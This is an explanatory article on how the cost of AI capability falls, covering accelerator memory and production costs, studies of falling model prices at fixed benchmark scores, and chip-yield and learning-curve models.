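# How Frontier Computing Capability Becomes Cheap: Chips, Memory, Algorithms, Quantisation and Serving

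## What a computation costs and what "cheaper" means

Large AI models run on expensive computers, but the cost of a given level of ability tends to fall quickly once a model has reached it. An ability that at first needs a laboratory's data centre is often sold for a small fraction of the price a year or two later, and sometimes a home computer can supply it. Several kinds of improvement contribute, though they do not all lower the same part of the cost. Chip factories throw away fewer faulty chips, memory makers fit more memory into each stack, and packaging firms join several small pieces of silicon into one large processor. Researchers publish methods that need less arithmetic, and programmers get more answers from existing machines.

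### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed recipe for combining them with text. *Training* is the search for good values of the weights. It takes weeks on thousands of accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, many of which are GPUs. *Inference* means running the finished model to get answers. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are often parts of words, and providers usually charge per million tokens. Engineers count the arithmetic in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), each a single multiplication or addition.

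A training bill is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price of an hour. In *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, Mytton reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for its H800 accelerators and arrived at $5.576 million, which implies about 2.8 million chip-hours. Mytton notes that this is not the fully loaded cost. A developer pays for training once per model, while the inference bill grows with every question. A forecast published by O'Reilly puts organisations' spending on cloud infrastructure at about $23 billion for inference and $19 billion for training, in the first year that inference costs more than training.

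### Why each token means a trip through memory

To generate a token, an accelerator combines the text so far with the model's weights. The weights are stored in HBM (high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor), and the processor can hold only a small fraction of them at a time. So for each new token, it fetches every weight it needs again and performs about two operations with each. In a *mixture of experts*, a common design, each token uses only some of the weights. The chip reads only these active weights, but the memory must still hold all of them.

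It also reads the *KV cache* (KV stands for "keys" and "values", two lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer). Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the software stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* tests hardware by replaying real coding sessions, in which a model works through a long job with tools. Those sessions grow beyond 100,000 tokens, and the hardware reads the earlier turns from the cache and processes only the new tokens.

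Memory therefore matters in two ways. Its *capacity* is how many bytes it holds, and its *bandwidth* is how many bytes the chip can read from it each second. Take a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. It fits on Nvidia's B200 accelerator, which has 192 gigabytes of memory and can read all the weights in 17.5 milliseconds at 8 terabytes a second. If it does this for every token, it can generate at most 57 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. If the cache takes a third of a megabyte per token, a session of 100,000 tokens adds 33 gigabytes to each read, and the limit drops to 46 tokens a second.

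Arithmetic contributes little to the cost of small workloads. Two operations on a two-byte weight make one operation per byte. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, similarly gives one or two operations per byte for small workloads, on chips designed for two or three hundred.

More memory capacity can raise a chip's total output even when bandwidth stays the same. The B300, the B200's successor, has 288 gigabytes but still reads 8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. A lone user of the invented model would get the same maximum speed as before. But the B200 has room for the weights and one long session, while the B300 has room for the weights and four. One pass over the weights can serve all four sessions at once, which engineers call batching, so the chip's total output would be about two and a half times as high.

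FLOP per second is therefore a poor guide to what inference costs, and it can err in either direction. According to Wing VC, low-precision arithmetic grew at least 56-fold from Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin generation while bandwidth grew 11-fold, which suggests that inference would lag behind arithmetic. Yet according to *AI chips*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first comparison concerns single chips, while the second also takes in memory and the links between chips.

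### The cost identity

The cost of getting a piece of work from a model breaks into three terms:

**cost per task = tokens per task × (cost of a chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour)**

A chip-hour is one accelerator for one hour, busy or idle. If it costs $3 and produces 6 million tokens, a million tokens cost 50 cents, and a task of 20,000 tokens costs one cent. This calculation treats all tokens alike, but prompt tokens cost less than output tokens because a chip can process a whole prompt in a few passes over the weights, while it needs a new pass for each token it generates. The calculation also covers only the cost of running the model, and excludes training, staff and profit.

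Chip yields, packaging and memory prices affect the cost of a chip-hour. Compilers (programs that translate a model's operations into instructions for a particular chip), quantisation (storing the model's numbers in fewer bits) and serving software affect the number of tokens per chip-hour. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two shrinks the invented model to 70 gigabytes and, ignoring the cache, doubles its single-user ceiling to 114 tokens a second. Halving the precision also roughly doubles a chip's arithmetic throughput, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) measures this part of the formula directly, as cost per million tokens, and describes hardware as improving in yearly jumps and software as improving every day.

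Better algorithms can lower the cost of a task in two ways. Designs that need less work per token, such as a mixture of experts, raise tokens per chip-hour, and models that reach the answer in fewer steps lower tokens per task. But tokens per task have also been rising. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, credit part of the past year's progress to letting models generate more intermediate steps before they answer, and O'Reilly points out that one task can become dozens of model calls once an agent searches, uses tools and checks its own work. A model with half the price per token costs twice as much to use if it writes four times as many tokens.

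The terms also do not move independently, since a better chip usually raises the cost of a chip-hour but raises the output by more. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300 with the P100 of 2016 and finds that, after inflation, the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and has about 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. The comparison uses peak arithmetic from specification sheets and ignores bandwidth, so the gain on any real workload may be quite different.

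### What one accelerator costs to make

An accelerator has three main components. The logic dies, cut from a silicon wafer, do the arithmetic; the HBM stores the data; and the packaging joins the two through dense, short connections. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of one B200 roughly as follows. The last line is the total minus the other items.

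| Part | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

Nvidia does not publish these costs, so Epoch AI assembled them from press reports, analysts' estimates and company disclosures, and gave each uncertain input a range. The memory is 192 gigabytes at about $15 per gigabyte. For the logic, Epoch assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. About 60 to 65 such dies fit on a wafer, and if 60% of them work, each working die costs around $450.

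The third line covers the dies and memory lost when a package fails its test. If 80% of packages pass, the $3,800 of silicon and memory in each good one costs $4,750, a loss of $950. Epoch AI allows for a packaging yield between 65% and 95%, so this is the least certain figure in the table, with a range of $420 to $1,700.

A newer estimate from Epoch AI puts memory's share higher still. Across the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, with logic at 13%, packaging at 15% and the rest at about 10%. Much of the gap between the 63% and the B200's 45% comes from a difference in accounting. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the newer series counts memory lost in failed packages as a memory cost, and doing the same for the B200 raises its memory share to about 57%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from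 newer chips, such as the B300, that carry more memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the trend to rising memory content.

The table omits the largest part of a B200's price, which is Nvidia's gross margin. Buyers pay a reported $30,000 to $40,000 for the chip, so the margin is about 80% of the price, though Nvidia must also pay for design and software out of it. Its realised margin on this generation is probably lower, because it sells most of these chips inside servers and racks. Even so, better manufacturing would have little direct effect on what buyers pay. If every logic die worked, instead of 60% of them, Nvidia would save about $360 per accelerator, or 1% of the selling price. More good chips from the same factory could still lower prices by easing a shortage, an effect that a parts bill doesn't measure.

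The cost of a chip-hour includes the rest of the data centre as well as the chip. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a chip-level estimate omits networking, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, the building and the land. For a one-gigawatt American site full of Nvidia's GB200 racks, Epoch AI estimates that the total cost of ownership, which combines capital and running costs, is $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. Servers make up 60% of such a site's cost, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

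The yearly figure comes to 97 cents an hour per kilowatt. If we assume, reasonably, that an accelerator and its share of the rack draw 2 kilowatts, a chip-hour costs about $1.94. Making a B200 costs $6,400, or 18 cents an hour over four years of continuous use, which is less than a tenth of the cost of a chip-hour.

### Four meanings of "cheaper"

People who say AI has become cheaper may mean that a chip or a million tokens costs less to *produce*. The seller knows this cost, and outsiders estimate it. Comparing one product's production cost with another's price can mislead. In Epoch AI's data on chip purchases, Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the dollar figure for the TPU is close to what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the one for the GB300 includes Nvidia's margin.

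"Cheaper" may mean a lower *list price*, which depends on competition and scarcity as well as cost. Hardware list prices have risen recently. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that prices of Nvidia-based servers were rising because of memory costs, and that Nvidia, with a gross margin of about 75%, was passing the increase on. Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 for each Rubin accelerator and $7.8 million for a full rack, compared with about $4 million for its GB300 predecessor.

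*Price at fixed performance* is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given benchmark score. It can fall even if no seller changes a price, because a new, cheaper model may reach the same score. The very steep declines people quote are usually of this kind (Epoch AI gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen). Finally, a capability may cross the threshold where it can *run at home*. For that, somebody has to publish the model's weights, and they have to fit in the memory of a machine that a private person can buy.

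An invented example shows how far these can diverge. In year one, only developer A has a model that passes a certain accounting test. A chip-hour costs A $3 and produces a million tokens, which A sells for $10. The model uses 2,000 tokens per problem. In year two, higher memory prices raise the cost of a chip-hour to $4, but new software doubles the number of tokens it produces. Demand is strong, and A raises its price to $12 per million tokens. Developer B then publishes the weights of a mixture-of-experts model that passes the same test. B charges $4 per million tokens, but its model uses 8,000 tokens per problem.

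| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| A's production cost per million tokens | $3 | $2 |
| A's list price per million tokens | $10 | $12 |
| Lowest price per million tokens for a passing model | $10 | $4 |
| Lowest price per problem | 2.0 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Memory needed to run a passing model at home | weights not public | 600 gigabytes |

Production cost has fallen by a third, while A's list price has risen by a fifth. Price at fixed performance has fallen by 60% per token but risen by 20% per solved problem, because B's long answers cost 3.2 cents each and A is still cheaper at 2.4 cents. B's price per token is low because each token uses few of the model's weights. B passes the test and can now be downloaded, but someone with a 24-gigabyte graphics card can't run it at home, because the machine would have to hold all 600 gigabytes of weights.

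## Price records: how fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Companies that sell access to AI models keep their costs secret but publish their prices, and independent testers publish the models' scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. Together these records show how fast a given level of ability gets cheaper. Published estimates of this rate range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year. Much of that spread comes from the choice of what to measure, as a small invented market shows.

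### Three measurements of one market

Suppose three companies sell models called Ash, Birch and Cedar. The scores are out of 100 on one test, and the prices are per million tokens.

| Model | Score | Price in January | Price in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Birch | 60 | $8.00 | $7.60 |
| Cedar | 80 | not yet on sale | $4.00 |

A *matched-model index* follows each model's own price. Ash and Birch both became 5% cheaper, so the index falls by 5%. Cedar doesn't affect the index because it has no January price for comparison.

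A *quality-adjusted*, or hedonic, index uses a regression to estimate how price varies with quality, then removes the effect of quality from the price change. In this market, ten extra points go with an estimated price increase of about 8%. The average price of the models on sale (the geometric mean, which suits percentage changes) fell from $5.66 to $4.87, or to 0.86 of its old level. Their average score rose from 50 to 60, an improvement worth about 8%. Dividing 0.86 by 1.08 gives about 0.80, so the quality-adjusted price fell by about 20%.

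The third method tracks the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score, which gives the price at fixed performance. The price of 60 points fell by 50%, from $8 in January to $4 in December. The price of 40 points fell by only 5%, because Ash was still the cheapest choice. The method gives no rate for 80 points, because no model on sale in January reached that score.

These are all prices per token. The price of an answer can move differently, as it did in the accounting test earlier.

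### The cheapest way to reach a score

Epoch AI's earlier range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year came from applying the third method to prices per token. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) reported the results for six benchmarks. It took an older model's score as a threshold and listed the cheaper models that later reached it. One of the benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. A year later Claude 3 Haiku reached the same score for 50 cents, and in December 2024 Phi 4 easily exceeded it for 12 cents. The line that Epoch AI fitted through these prices falls 40-fold a year.

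The highest rates come from short records. In Epoch AI's table, the rate of about 900-fold a year is for matching GPT-4o on the same exam. Across four models, that price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months, and the yearly rate assumes that the same pace would have lasted for twelve. Rates near 9-fold are for matching the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the table follows for 16 to 19 months on different tests. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest falls were all recent and might not persist.

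In September 2026 Epoch AI published a larger analysis that measures the cost of answering a question instead of the price of a token. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026). For successive dates in the past three years, the analysis finds the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by 47% a quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year. It fell faster for mathematics, at 16-fold to 19-fold a year, and more slowly for game puzzles, at 7-fold to 10-fold.

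The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. It drops by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) at first, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Any average rate therefore depends on the mix of new and old score levels a researcher includes.

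Roodman and Bye's main example comes from GPQA Diamond. A model released on 31 January 2025 could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheap models, did as well for $0.0004 per question. The cost fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is far above the 13-fold average and close to the rate for brand-new scores. Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, but the release date is that of o3-mini, a smaller version, so the figure probably belongs to o3-mini.

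Costs fell less steadily on other tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they hardly moved between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). TechSpot also notes that Epoch AI's own price data begin in 2023. Roodman and Bye's statement that the 13-fold pace has lasted five years therefore relies on rougher evidence for the first two. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese press account of the report, repeats two more of Epoch AI's cautions: some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and three years of data are too few to establish every trend.

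Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2026) calculated the rate differently in *The Price of Progress* and got a somewhat lower figure. They took old prices from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website, using the cheapest provider for each model, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a test of software repair) and a mathematics competition. The result for SWE-bench Verified is much less certain because it uses only 19 models, compared with 93 for GPQA Diamond.

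They then removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted a regression of cost on score and date to the rest. At a fixed score, the cost falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. When they split the GPQA Diamond results into bands by score, the cost in the highest band fell 31-fold a year and in the lowest only 1.7-fold. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding that prices fall fastest near the top. (They also divide the decline into causes, and estimate that better algorithms contribute about 3-fold a year.)

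Measured prices have fallen faster on coding tests. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* (2025) uses WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning programming tasks, and finds that the cost of achieving a given score halved about every two months between 2023 and 2025, a 64-fold fall per year. Other reasonable fits give annual falls of between 33-fold and about 150-fold. GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task in June 2023, and two years later Llama 3.3 70B got the same score for 0.14 cents. The calculation applies summer 2025 prices to earlier months, which causes little error for closed models because their sellers seldom change prices.

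### An index of the whole market

If sellers seldom change the price of an existing model, a matched-model index should barely fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tests this on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms).

For the quality-adjusted index Zhu needs a single measure of ability, and no benchmark has tested every model. So Zhu estimates one from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, much as an examiner might grade pupils who sat different papers:

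**logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error**

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points reflect a larger difference in ability. In a second regression, Zhu fits the logarithm of each price to the model's ability and the month, and the month effects form the index. Zhu repeats this regression over moving 13-month windows because the extra price buyers pay for ability has been shrinking.

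The quality-adjusted index falls by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59% (in natural logarithms, 0.51 a year, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.89). The average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. The entire decline comes from new models that offered more ability at similar prices, as Cedar did in the invented market.

The fall also came in jumps. February and September 2025 account for half of the total change, driven mainly by DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February and two small versions of GPT-5 in September. From January to July 2026 the index had no net fall, with movements adding up to +0.05 (interval −0.19 to +0.28). Zhu concludes that a rate from such a short and uneven period can't support a forecast.

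Zhu's index relies on benchmarks, some of which may be unreliable. If a developer's training data contain a test's questions, the model scores above its real ability, and the index counts an improvement that buyers never received. Zhu looked for signs of this contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Nine could be checked, and six of those behave differently for models from different years, which is consistent with contamination but could have other causes.

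Zhu then recalculated everything without those six. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the yearly decline dropped from 0.51 to 0.34 and its interval now includes zero. The decline can change even when the ranking doesn't, because a price index also depends on how far apart the models are. Zhu also tried two other ways of handling the uncertainty in the ability scores. Across all the combinations, the decline ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 a year, or from 29% to 59%, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

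### Why the rates differ

The table puts the main results into one unit: the number by which the price is divided each year.

| Source | What it follows | Period | Divided each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | Cheapest token at a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest answer at a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
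| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Token prices across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, matched-model | Each model's own token price | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |

These rates suit different purposes. A firm that tests every new model on one fixed task and switches to the cheapest that passes can compare its savings with the results of Roodman and Bye or of Gundlach and colleagues. A firm that never changes its model should expect something like Zhu's 7%. Statisticians who want to know how much AI service a country's spending has bought need an index of the whole market. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index, without hedonic adjustment, and this method would miss most of the decline in AI prices.

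The measured rate of price decline depends on whether a study tracks the cheapest seller or the whole market. Zhu gives every listing the same weight, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. Gundlach and colleagues find that their own estimate of the rate drops by almost half when they include models that weren't good value.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of ability, and those prices fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. But by January 2025, 14 models had already passed the lower level and 7 the higher one, so the steepest part of the fall was probably over.

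Weighting models by use might close much of the gap. Zhu had usage figures for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers. In 2025 the quality-adjusted price of these models fell about 7-fold unweighted and about 20-fold weighted by use. Both figures are in the range of the threshold studies, but they cover one marketplace in one year and have wide uncertainty intervals.

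Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of running a whole test rather than the price per token, so their figures include the extra tokens that newer reasoning models write. They give this as one reason why their rate of price decline is lower than Epoch AI's 2025 range.

Zhu tried to build an index per completed task but could not establish a decline. The three versions give yearly log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and every interval includes zero. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to use those counts for every earlier month. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. They do not support the 13-fold estimate, but these limitations make them too weak to contradict it.

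The period covered may affect the measured rate. Adamczewski's data reach back to the first commercial language models, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may fall unusually fast when a technology is very young. But an early start doesn't guarantee a high rate. Zhu cites a quality-adjusted OECD index that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, which is only 2.4-fold a year.

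Annualising a price fall measured over a short period can also produce a very high rate. The newsletter Latent Space reports that in summer 2026 Luna matched the March score of OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis' index, at about one-thirteenth of the price per token. It converts that four-month fall into roughly 2,000-fold a year, but advises readers to discount the figure because developers train on public benchmarks to some extent.

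Moving the end date of a price series by a few weeks can also change the result. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and the price of the larger GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, as Willison (2026) reported the same day. Existing models rarely get such cuts. Zhu's series ends that month, and any page archived before the 30th would still show the old price. An earlier version of Zhu's paper included August and reported a decline of 0.73 a year. Zhu removed that month because its prices came from a different source, and for the 203 models with a price in both July and August the median change was zero.

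**Contamination** affects the threshold studies as well as Zhu's index. If a small model was trained on a test's questions, it can pass the threshold cheaply without having the ability the score is supposed to represent, and the recorded price then falls faster than the price of that ability. Zhu attempted to correct for this, and the correction removed between a third and more than half of the decline in the index. Neither Epoch AI's average nor the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues includes such a correction.

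**List price or price paid.** All these studies start from posted prices. Large customers negotiate discounts, and many providers charge less for work that can wait or for text that the system has already processed. The prices buyers pay have fallen faster than the records show if discounts have grown, and more slowly if they have shrunk. Zhu also notes that in a subsidised market, prices may be far from providers' costs. A low price may mean that serving the model has become cheap, or that an investor is covering part of the cost.

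### Fewer tokens for old tasks, more for new ones

The cost of an answer falls both because the price per token drops and because newer models can reach the same score with fewer tokens. The GPQA Diamond example gives a rough idea of the second effect. Latent Space gives Luna's price after the cut as $1.20 per million output tokens, so $0.0004 buys at most 330 of them, and fewer at the old price. For the earlier model, 30 cents would buy 7,500 output tokens even at a high price of $40 per million. If both costs reflect list prices, the number of tokens per question fell at least 20-fold in a year and a half.

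The cost of a correct answer also depends on how often a model is right. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines cost-of-pass as the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. A model that costs one cent per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of two cents. Gundlach and colleagues cite declines in this measure of 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024. A blog post from the company CatalystNeuro, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, uses Artificial Analysis's cost-per-task figures to estimate that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

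Although a fixed level of ability is getting cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available models through a benchmark has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and write more before they answer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per test, and the link was weaker for the mathematics and software tests. In one extreme case, o3 at its highest setting cost OpenAI about $3,000 per task on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark.

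List prices show a similar split. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 prices by hand and sorted the models into three tiers by price. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. The sample is small, and a model that becomes cheap enough moves to another tier. The results therefore show what sellers charge in each part of the market, but are weak evidence of how the price of a fixed ability changes.

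The cost of new abilities can rise while the cost of old ones falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, makes new tasks possible largely by teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs. A new ability therefore tends to be expensive at first, but the cost of reaching the same level then falls quickly.

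Suppose a benchmark costs $100 to run on today's best model. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, achieving the same score a year from now would cost $10 to $20, while running the benchmark on the best model of that time would cost $300 to $1,800. A buyer who always uses the newest model would therefore pay more every year, but one who can wait would pay much less. If the price of a new score kept falling at the initial 66% a quarter that Roodman and Bye found, a $1,000 run would cost about $13 a year later.

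## Factory records and cost models: chip yields and process learning

Posted prices show how fast AI gets cheaper, but little about why. Chip manufacturing records go back much further. Factories test every die they make, economists have decades of data on chip prices and shipments, and researchers have built cost models from both kinds of data. Most of the evidence below concerns logic dies.

### How a defect kills a die

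A chip factory builds its dies on a round silicon wafer, usually 300 millimetres across, by adding and etching one patterned layer after another. A modern process has hundreds of steps, and a fault in any of them can ruin a circuit. A dust particle may join two wires that should be separate, or block the light that prints a wire and leave a gap in it. Whether a particle does harm depends on its size and where it lands. One that would bridge two tightly packed wires may be harmless in an emptier part of the die. Defect density is therefore the number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

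Engineers test each die before cutting up the wafer and map the failures. The pattern often hints at the cause. A line of dead dies suggests a scratch from handling, and a ring of them near the edge suggests a machine that treats the edge differently from the centre. Failures that recur at the same position in every exposure point to a flaw in the mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern. To locate the fault within a die, software compares the die's wrong outputs with the outputs of simulated faults and lists the most likely locations. Engineers can then cut into the die there, examine it under a microscope, and trace the damage back to a machine or a step, which they can fix to improve every later wafer.

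### From defect density to yield

If fatal defects fall at random and independently of each other, a die of area A catches A × D of them on average, where D is the defect density. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance that it catches none, which is the yield:

**Y = exp(−A·D)**

Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and each die measures 800 square millimetres, about as large as AI dies get. The wafer has enough area for 88 dies, but only about 64 fit, because rectangular dies leave gaps at the wafer's round edge. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average die has 0.8 defects and 45% of dies work. That gives 29 good dies at roughly $690 each. If engineers halve the defect density to 0.05, the yield rises to 67%. The same wafer then gives 43 good dies at roughly $465 each, so the factory makes 48% more working chips with the same machines.

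Small dies gain much less. At 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone chip, the same improvement raises the yield only from 90% to 95%.

The formula underestimates the yield of large dies. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, trace the discovery of this problem to 1964 and explain that defects tend to cluster. Clustering raises the yield because further defects on a die that has already failed make no difference. If 64 fatal defects fall at random on a wafer with 64 dies, about 24 dies will have none. If the defects all fall on one quarter of the wafer, at least 48 dies will have none, although the average defect density is the same.

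The improved formulas treat the defect density as something that varies from place to place. Write λ for A × D, the average number of defects per die. Murphy assumed that the local value of λ follows a triangular distribution between zero and twice the average, which gives a yield of ((1 − exp(−λ)) ÷ λ)². The negative binomial model uses a more flexible distribution:

**Y = (1 + λ/a)^(−a)**

Here *a* is the cluster parameter, and a smaller value means stronger clustering. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *a* is typically between about 0.3 and 7, and above 4 or 5 there is practically no clustering, so the Poisson formula is adequate. Engineers can estimate *a* from their own factory's records, using the average number of defects per die and how much that number varies. When *a* = 1, the formula reduces to an older one by Seeds.

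The choice of formula matters most for a large die on a new and dirty process, as these yields for the 800-square-millimetre die show.

| Formula | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 45% | 2% |
| Murphy | 47% | 6% |
| Negative binomial, *a* = 2 | 51% | 11% |
| Seeds | 56% | 20% |

At the higher density, the Poisson formula predicts one good die per wafer, while the negative binomial with *a* = 2 predicts seven.

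Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, use the negative binomial in a cost model of whole chips. They find that defects account for more than half of the manufacturing cost of a single 800-square-millimetre die on a 5-nanometre process. The example above gives a similar share, since at 45% yield, 55% of the wafer's cost goes on dies that don't work. Their result is the main economic argument for splitting a large die into chiplets. Epoch AI's assumption that 60% of the B200's logic dies work implies somewhat fewer defects, at 0.06 or 0.07 per square centimetre, depending on the formula.

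A chipmaker can still sell some defective dies. A GPU repeats the same small processor many times, so the maker can switch off a damaged one and sell the die as a slower product. In the example with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson distribution implies that 23 of the 64 dies have exactly one defect. If repeated processors fill 70% of the die's area, the maker can rescue about 16 of those. If a perfect die sells for $1,000 and a rescued one for $600, revenue per wafer rises by a third, from $29,000 to $38,600, with no change in the defect rate. This practice also makes quoted yields ambiguous, because the same wafer has a yield of 45% if the maker counts only perfect dies and 70% if it counts every die it can sell.

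### Learning by doing

Defect density falls as a factory gains experience, and economists have a general formula for such effects. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, for aeroplanes, that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. In symbols,

**C = C₁ × X^(−w)**

where X is the number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first and *w* sets the speed. The share by which cost falls per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−w). At a learning rate of 20%, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in output, bring the cost down to 11% of its starting value.

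Rising chip yields could produce a curve like this by themselves. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that a factory may have to throw away 90% of its output early in a chip's life and less than 10% later. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each good chip by a factor of nine, about the same as ten doublings at 20%. But yield can't exceed 100%, so a mature process has little left to gain. In the earlier example, perfect yield would only cut the cost of a die from $465 to about $310.

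Irwin and Klenow tested the law on DRAM, the ordinary memory chips in computers. They had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from quarterly shipments for 32 firms and average market prices from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip. They assumed that each firm chooses how much to produce given what its rivals produce, which implies that a firm with a larger market share earns a larger margin. With a figure for how strongly demand responds to price, they could then work back from price to cost. They also allowed for firms that accept thin margins early on because producing more now will lower their costs later.

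The estimated learning rates run from 10% to 27% and average 20%. To study spillovers, Irwin and Klenow let a firm's experience include its own past output plus some fraction of other firms' output. A firm learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of its own, whether the other firm was in the same country or abroad. Since the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as much as any single firm, rivals' output still contributed more experience in total. Little of this learning carried over from one generation to the next, and the effect was marginally significant in two of the seven generations. The main weakness is that the costs are inferred. Any research spending that improved a chip after production began, for instance, also counts as learning by doing.

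A newer study looks at the kind of factory that makes AI chips. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, use 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported what they paid foundries (factories that make other companies' designs) for wafers. The learning rate depends heavily on whose experience they include:

| Experience that lowers a supplier's cost | Learning rate per doubling |
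|---|---|
| Its own output of the same technology | 4.5% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% |

The reason is how late entrants priced their wafers. When Chinese foundries began to offer 90-nanometre wafers, they charged much less than the Taiwanese and Japanese leaders had at first, and their prices then fell only slowly. The slow decline looks like weak learning in a model without spillovers, but once spillovers are included, the low starting price suggests that the newcomers had already learned from the leaders. Goldberg and colleagues found the same pattern in other technologies and other follower countries, which makes early Chinese subsidies a less convincing explanation, though they can't rule subsidies out. Even with spillovers, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from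 one made abroad.

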